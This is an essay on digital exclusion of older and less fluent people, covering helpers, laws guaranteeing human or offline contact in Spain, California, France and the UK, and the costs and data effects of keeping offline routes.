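In co-design, future users help decide what a service should do, rather than only testing it once it exists. The Older People's Commissioner for Wales found that developers rarely involve older people in this way. When developers do involve them, it is often for show or only at the last stage of testing. By then a team can still make the type larger, but it is too late to decide that the service should start with a phone call. The review also describes a vicious circle in which older people avoid products that don't suit them, and developers conclude that older people aren't interested in technology.

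In the *Keeping In Touch Everyday (KITE) Project*, Louise Robinson and colleagues (2009) worked with people who had mild to moderate dementia, and with their carers, to design something that would help them stay independent. Earlier technology for people with dementia had concentrated on safety and on what carers and professionals wanted. The people in the workshops wanted two-way communication so that they could contact someone themselves, so the team built prototypes of an armband and an electronic notepad. But a research team has little to lose by changing a prototype, while a bank that changes its mind about a branch may have to pay for it for years.

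A clinic could show that its consultation was genuine by publishing, before the first meeting, a list of the decisions still open. Afterwards it could report what people asked for, what it changed, and why it refused the rest. If it had already fixed the date for closing its phone line, people would see from the list that the date was not open to discussion.

### When a helper does the clicking

The representative a less fluent person sees most often is usually a relative. Two-thirds of the people in Age UK's partially excluded group have help going online some or all of the time. Vincent, 92, doesn't answer messages on his mobile phone in case they are scams, but shows them to his son the next time he sees him. Older people can also be the helpers. Andrew, 82, scans and forwards post for his stepdaughter in Melbourne, and Linda, 78, fills in online forms for older neighbours.

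A helper's clicks may record what the person asked for, what the helper thinks she wants, or what suits the helper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic asks 100 less fluent patients whether they would rather use an app or the phone, and 90 would rather phone. Helpers fill in 66 of the forms. Half of the helpers ask the patient and record her answer. The others give their own preference, which is the app 70% of the time. The share of these 66 forms that favour the app is:

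(0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 70%) = 40%

If the other 34 patients answer for themselves, the app gets about 30% of all the answers, three times its true support. The clinic could reduce the error by asking who filled in the form and whether that person had checked with the patient.

The helper's interests matter too. Cynthia's nephew may prefer an app because it saves him a trip to the bank, and if the bank closed its phone line, he might have to do more for her. The bank should count his time as his own interest, not as his aunt's preference.

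Recording who did what requires separate access for the helper, and the usual arrangements differ in how much they reveal and permit.

| Arrangement | What the helper can do | Whose action the record shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Everything the customer can | The customer's | Theft can look like ordinary spending |
| View-only log-in | Check the balance and payments | The helper's | Less privacy, and no help with paying |
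| Log-in with a spending limit | Pay routine bills | The helper's | Large, urgent bills have to wait |
| Power of attorney | Almost anything within its terms | The helper's, if the bank's system allows it | It takes time to arrange, and misuse can be costly |

More access makes a helper more useful but also more dangerous. Suppose a customer has £10,000 in her account. A dishonest helper with her password could take all of it in an evening. If the helper had a limit of £100 a week and the bank posted her a paper statement every month, the theft might reach about £400 before she could notice. But the same limit would stop an honest helper from paying £600 to repair her boiler. The statement is useful with or without a limit, because it lets her check what the helper has done without relying on the helper to show her.

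Privacy can matter even when the helper is honest. A woman may be happy for her daughter to book her appointments but not to read her test results, and a nephew who expects to inherit may disapprove of his aunt's spending. Age UK adds that making people rely on relatives can infantilise adults who manage their lives well, "just not online".

People without a suitable relative have to find help elsewhere. Arvind remembers when people could get it at the library, but says that libraries have closed. The staff who help Cynthia with her forms work for the surgery rather than for her, but they see which questions confuse people and how many patients come to the desk because they can't finish a form. A surgery that wants to know what its less fluent patients need could start by asking its receptionists.

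## Legal rights to a human or an offline route

A GP surgery can ask its receptionists what patients need and still close the front desk, unless the law requires it to keep an alternative to online booking. Such a duty protects the patients who need that alternative, however few they are and even if nobody has found out what they want.

Training on annotators' choices led the clinic's assistant to suggest the app to nearly everyone, because most annotators were fluent. Suppose the law required every answer about appointments to include a way to book offline. In training, that would be a constraint that no score could override:

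maximise over π: average score − β × KL(π, π_ref), with π(a) = 0 for every answer *a* without an offline route

This rules out answer A, which gives only the app instructions. Answer B gives only the phone number, and C gives both the number and the app instructions. Annotators preferred C to B 79% of the time, so the assistant would nearly always give C. Cynthia would get the number even if the clinic had recruited only digitally fluent annotators.

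Existing laws mostly regulate what a service provides, so a clinic could keep a phone line open but train an assistant that never mentions it.

### Accessible websites, human staff and offline routes

Campaigners often ask for accessible websites, human staff and offline routes together, but these help different people.

| | Accessible website | Staff on live chat | AI on an ordinary phone line | Staffed counter |
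|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind man who uses a screen reader | Helps | Helps if the chat works with it | Helps | Helps if he can get there |
| App user with a problem the chatbot can't handle | No help | Helps | Probably no help | Helps |
| Woman with no internet who wants a routine appointment | No help | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Deaf man with no internet | No help | No help | No help | Helps |

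A law that guarantees access to a human but not an offline route, or the reverse, can leave out people who need the one it omits. For example, a service might offer human staff only through online chat, or have an AI answer its phone line.

The European Accessibility Act, which has applied to services since June 2025, mainly concerns websites, apps and devices. Online shops, banks and phone companies, among others, must make their digital services usable by disabled people, and banks must explain theirs in language no harder than upper-intermediate level. This may let someone with poor eyesight bank without help, but the act doesn't oblige banks to keep a counter open. The Centre for Ageing Better asks for better design, and also for offline options such as paper tickets and cash, because it expects some people will never go online.

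### Five rules compared

| | Who must comply | What they must provide | Time limit | Penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's customer service law | Large companies, and utilities, transport and postal firms of any size | Contact by post, phone and electronic means, and a person on request | Three minutes for 95% of requests, "on average" | Fines under general consumer law | In force, but companies have until 28 December to adapt |
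| California's AB 1609 | Private businesses with revenue above $500 million | A person on request | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Up to $5,000 or $10,000 per violation (reports differ) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| French ruling on online procedures | Government bodies that make a procedure online-only | Help and, for residence permits, another route if the online one fails | None | A court can annul the rule | In force since 2022 |
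| European Accessibility Act | Banks, online shops and some other services, except very small firms | Accessible digital services | None for replying to customers | Each country sets its own | In force for services since June 2025 |
| UK access-to-cash rules | The largest banks and building societies | Cash services where a closure would leave a significant gap | Before the closure | Fines with no fixed maximum | In force since September 2024 |

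### Three minutes in Spain

Spain's law came four years after Carlos San Juan's petition about banks. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bans companies from relying solely on answering machines or similar systems. A chatbot must offer a person from its main menu at any point in the conversation, so a company that moved "speak to someone" to the fourth menu to raise its containment rate would break the law. Companies also can't count a call as answered until the caller has been able to explain the problem and ask for a person, and they can't hang up because the queue is long. People aged 65 or over and disabled people get priority on the phone. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied.

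The three-minute limit is ambiguous because the law requires companies to answer 95% of requests in under three minutes "on average". Suppose that of 100 callers, 60 wait half a minute, 35 wait six minutes and 5 wait an hour. The first 95 waited about two and a half minutes on average, so the company might argue that it had complied, although only 60 callers reached someone within three minutes.

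The law also defines a customer as someone who has bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised offer, so a person who gives up while trying to open an account online may have no rights under it. One article extends the law to central government, but the preamble limits this to cases where the government acts as a business, so the law may not cover pension claims.

Banks, the target of San Juan's petition, largely follow separate rules, which give customers a weaker right to reach a person than they have with electricity companies. Banks must consider a customer's age and digital skills when choosing which channels to provide, but the rules set no three-minute limit. Customers also can't make a formal complaint to a bank by phone, because it has to be on paper or in electronic form.

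El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026) gives 28 December 2026 as the end of the law's adaptation period, so nobody can yet measure what the law has achieved.

### Fifteen minutes in California

California's bill originally gave large companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person by chat or phone, according to the office of its sponsor, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026). The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) that the limits were too rigid.

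The objection has some force. A company that gets 100 calls an hour, each lasting ten minutes, needs about 17 people to answer them. If its website fails and calls triple, it needs 50. It would have to pay 33 extra people who usually had little to do, or break the law when calls surged. According to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), the final version lets a company that can't provide a person within 15 minutes schedule a conversation within one business day. This answers much of the objection, although a scheduled conversation is harder to use for someone who has borrowed a neighbour's phone.

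Business groups also objected to making companies provide help by phone. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, wanted the law to make clear that live chat, messaging or email would be enough. An earlier version let the customer choose between text, email and phone, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If the company could choose instead, a customer without internet access might have a right to human help but no way to reach it. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law also requires companies to post contact details on their websites, where that customer couldn't read them.

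PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) lists the maximum fine as $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy lists it as $10,000. Either amount is tiny for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the deterrent depends on how many violations are fined.

Suppose each unmet request counts as a violation and a conversation with a human costs the company $7. Ignoring requests would save money only if fewer than about 1 in 700 ignored requests led to a $5,000 fine. The actual share could be that low, because only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and people who have given up on a company may not complain to a prosecutor either. Enforcement would work better if officials tested the phone lines themselves.

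The law may also change how companies buy software. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service systems, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it cheaper for a company to transfer a customer to a person, but it gives Zendesk a reason to design systems that keep customers talking to the AI.

A proposed New York City rule would require companies that use automated customer service to disclose the automation, let customers speak to a person, and stop sending them back to menus that don't answer their questions (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Companies would have to provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", a standard that is more workable than a fixed time limit when demand surges but harder to enforce. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, complains that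 states are acting while the federal government leaves some consumers stuck with chatbots.

### When a government service can be online-only

In 2021 the French government decreed that foreigners seeking a residence permit would have to apply online. Several organisations that support foreigners challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In June 2022 the court held that the government may make an online procedure compulsory, but only if people keep normal access to the service and can exercise their rights in practice. According to the Conseil d'État's *Can individuals be obliged to carry out administrative procedures online?*, the government must consider how complex the procedure is and what difficulties users may have.

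Residence permits needed stronger safeguards because someone whose application goes unrecorded could lose the right to stay in France. The government had to help people who struggled with the website and give them another way to apply if they still couldn't use it.

The right to apply by another route is narrow. According to a summary of a ruling by the Tribunal administratif de Versailles, a lower court, it covers only applicants who have done everything required, including asking for help, and still cannot apply online because of the website's design or operation. An applicant without a computer therefore gets help applying online but has no general right to a paper form.

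Spain's law lets any customer ask for a person, and Denmark lets people apply for an exemption from digital letters. France makes people try the website first, which keeps the number of offline applications low. It also gives the government a reason to repair the website, since every fault sends more people to the offline route. But applicants may lose weeks proving that the website doesn't work, while worrying about their right to stay in the country.

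A court can also accept a poor alternative. In Seine-Saint-Denis, near Paris, foreigners could ask for an appointment by post, but the local authority gave postal requests no priority. The Tribunal administratif de Montreuil (2022) still counted post as an alternative to the online service, and noted that the applicants had not shown it was impossible to get an appointment that way. In Spain, by contrast, the company would have had to prove that its service met the standard.

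France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseure des droits, later criticised public bodies that were still moving everything online in the hope of cutting staff. According to Vie publique, a French public information website, 70% of the complaints she received about foreigners' rights concerned residence permits. That share may partly reflect how many people need a permit, so it doesn't show how often the online procedure caused the problem.

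An online booking system can block access to an office that is still open. Catalonia addressed this by changing its public administration law so that an appointment can never be compulsory (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). Someone without internet access can walk in, though they may have to queue.

The Swiss canton of Geneva has the broadest wording. In 2023 its voters added a right to digital integrity to the cantonal constitution, including a right to an offline life. Being in the constitution makes this right harder for a later government to remove than an ordinary rule. But it sets no limit on waiting times and doesn't specify which counters must stay open, so a resident who wants to enforce it may have to convince a court of what it requires.

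### Britain and a possible UN treaty

Britain's strongest specific protection is for access to cash. A large bank can't close a branch until it has replaced any cash services the closure would leave the area without. The rule doesn't help people who need to discuss something like a power of attorney in person.

The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes giving support that meets the needs of vulnerable people. A customer whose bank sends every query to an app could argue that the bank has failed in this duty. But the duty doesn't itself require any firm to keep a branch, so whether she can speak to someone in person depends largely on how the bank and its regulator interpret "good outcomes".

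Laws against age discrimination only partly protect people who struggle to use online services. The Older People's Commissioner for Wales points out that UK data protection law has no provision that directly prevents age discrimination in automated decisions. Even if it did, the provision wouldn't help a 30-year-old benefit claimant who couldn't prove his identity online, because he would be disadvantaged by his lack of digital fluency rather than his age.

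Age UK (2026) wants the government to guarantee offline access to all essential services by law, with separate legislation to protect face-to-face banking. It also asks for minimum standards for apps and for the help given to people who have trouble online. Together, these measures would cover more people than any of the five rules in the table. Parliament would have to define "essential" and decide how good the offline service must be, because otherwise a council could comply by providing a phone line without answering the calls.

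In April 2025, the UN Human Rights Council agreed to set up a working group to draft a treaty on the rights of older people. The convention on disability rights took about five years from the creation of its drafting committee to adoption, so this treaty may be years away. It would bind only countries that ratified it, and they would still need national laws specifying which organisations must provide a staffed phone line. But it could give campaigners a standard to cite when a government lets an essential service go online-only. People under about 60 who are less digitally fluent would probably have to rely on other protections.

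### What it costs to keep two systems

CalChamber warned in an earlier letter (CalChamber, 2026) that California's bill would bring "massive costs" that would affect the quality and price of services. Offline contact does cost more. The British government's 2012 Digital Efficiency Report estimated that a phone transaction could cost almost 20 times as much as a digital one, and a face-to-face transaction about 50 times as much. Those ratios are old, and AI may have made phone calls cheaper since then.

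Suppose a service handles a million contacts a year (these figures are invented). An online contact costs 20p and a phone call £4, and keeping the phone line open costs another £300,000 no matter how few people use it.

| | Everyone phones | 10% phone | 2% phone | Online only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online contacts | £0 | £180,000 | £196,000 | £200,000 |
| Phone calls | £4,000,000 | £400,000 | £80,000 | £0 |
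| Keeping the line open | £300,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 | £0 |
| Total | £4,300,000 | £880,000 | £576,000 | £200,000 |
| Full cost per phone call | £4.30 | £7 | £19 | – |

Each call does become more expensive as fewer people phone, as the objection says, but the total cost falls. A service that keeps its phone line for 10% of contacts still saves 83% of what it would save by going online-only. If ten services shared the fixed cost, a call would cost £5.50 when 2% of contacts were by phone. Banks share the cost of banking hubs in a similar way.

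Closing the line when 10% of contacts are by phone would save the service another £680,000, but some of that cost would move to other people. If each of those 100,000 contacts took half an hour of a relative's time, worth £12 an hour, relatives would bear £600,000. If some callers gave up, the service would save even more, because it spends nothing on people who go without help. A manager who counts only the service's own budget would record both the relatives' unpaid work and the lost callers as efficiency gains.

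Running an offline system alongside an online one can slow improvement. When a benefits office changes a rule, it has to update its online form, its paper form and its instructions to phone staff. It may put off a useful change because all three have to be ready at once. A phone line can also make managers complacent about a bad website, since people who fail online call instead.

An office that keeps its phone line can use the calls to improve its website. If staff note which page each caller had trouble with, the office can learn which to fix first. The line also lets it serve people when the website is down, including its most digitally fluent users. But the line still creates extra work, and an office with a small budget may have to choose between better software and more phone staff, so the ethical case for keeping the line depends partly on what else the office could do with the money.

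### Better served but harder to see

An effective right to a human or an offline route can make less fluent people even rarer in the data from online services. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, 23 of them less fluent, and they can book only through an online assistant. All 77 fluent patients use it, 12 of the less fluent patients use it with help, and the other 11 don't book. Less fluent people are then 13.5% of the assistant's users but 23% of the clinic's patients, a representation ratio of 0.59.

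A new law makes the clinic reopen its phone line. Of the 23 less fluent patients, 20 now phone and 3 still use the assistant. Everyone can book, but less fluent people are under 4% of the assistant's users, and the ratio has fallen to 0.16. If the clinic trains the next version on conversations with the assistant's users, it may become harder for those three to use. A manager who looks only at the assistant's records may also conclude that hardly any patients struggle with technology, and question why the clinic is paying for a phone line.

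The clinic can avoid this by recording offline contacts too, and Spain's law could serve as a model. Companies there must give a customer who complains by phone or post a reference number and, on request, a receipt showing what she said and when. They must also evaluate their service every year and pay for an independent audit, which checks that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. But a company can't survey a customer's satisfaction until it has resolved her problem, so someone who gives up first may never get a survey.

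A receptionist could note whether the caller had tried online first, who was calling, and whether the call solved the problem. If this took 20 seconds per call, doing so for 100,000 calls would take about 556 hours. At £15 an hour, it would cost around £8,300, or about 1% of the £880,000 in the earlier example.

The clinic doesn't need to record every call in this detail, provided that it counts them all and takes a random sample. It can then combine the two routes:

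overall success = (share online × success online) + (share offline × success offline)

If 80% of contacts are online, and 90% of online contacts and 60% of offline contacts succeed, the overall success rate is 84%. A sample of 400 offline contacts would estimate the offline rate to within about 5 percentage points and the overall rate to within about 1. These records would show whether people got what they needed. To learn which answers people preferred, the clinic could invite some callers to compare two answers by phone.

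Some people would refuse to let the clinic use their calls to train an AI system, and a woman who phones because she doesn't trust the internet with her data could fairly object. Spain's law requires a company to get a customer's express consent before recording a call. The clinic should also let her book even if she refuses. It could still count her call and note whether she got an appointment, without keeping her name or voice. Her opinion of the assistant's answers would stay out of the training data, so she would still depend on the law to keep the phone line open.
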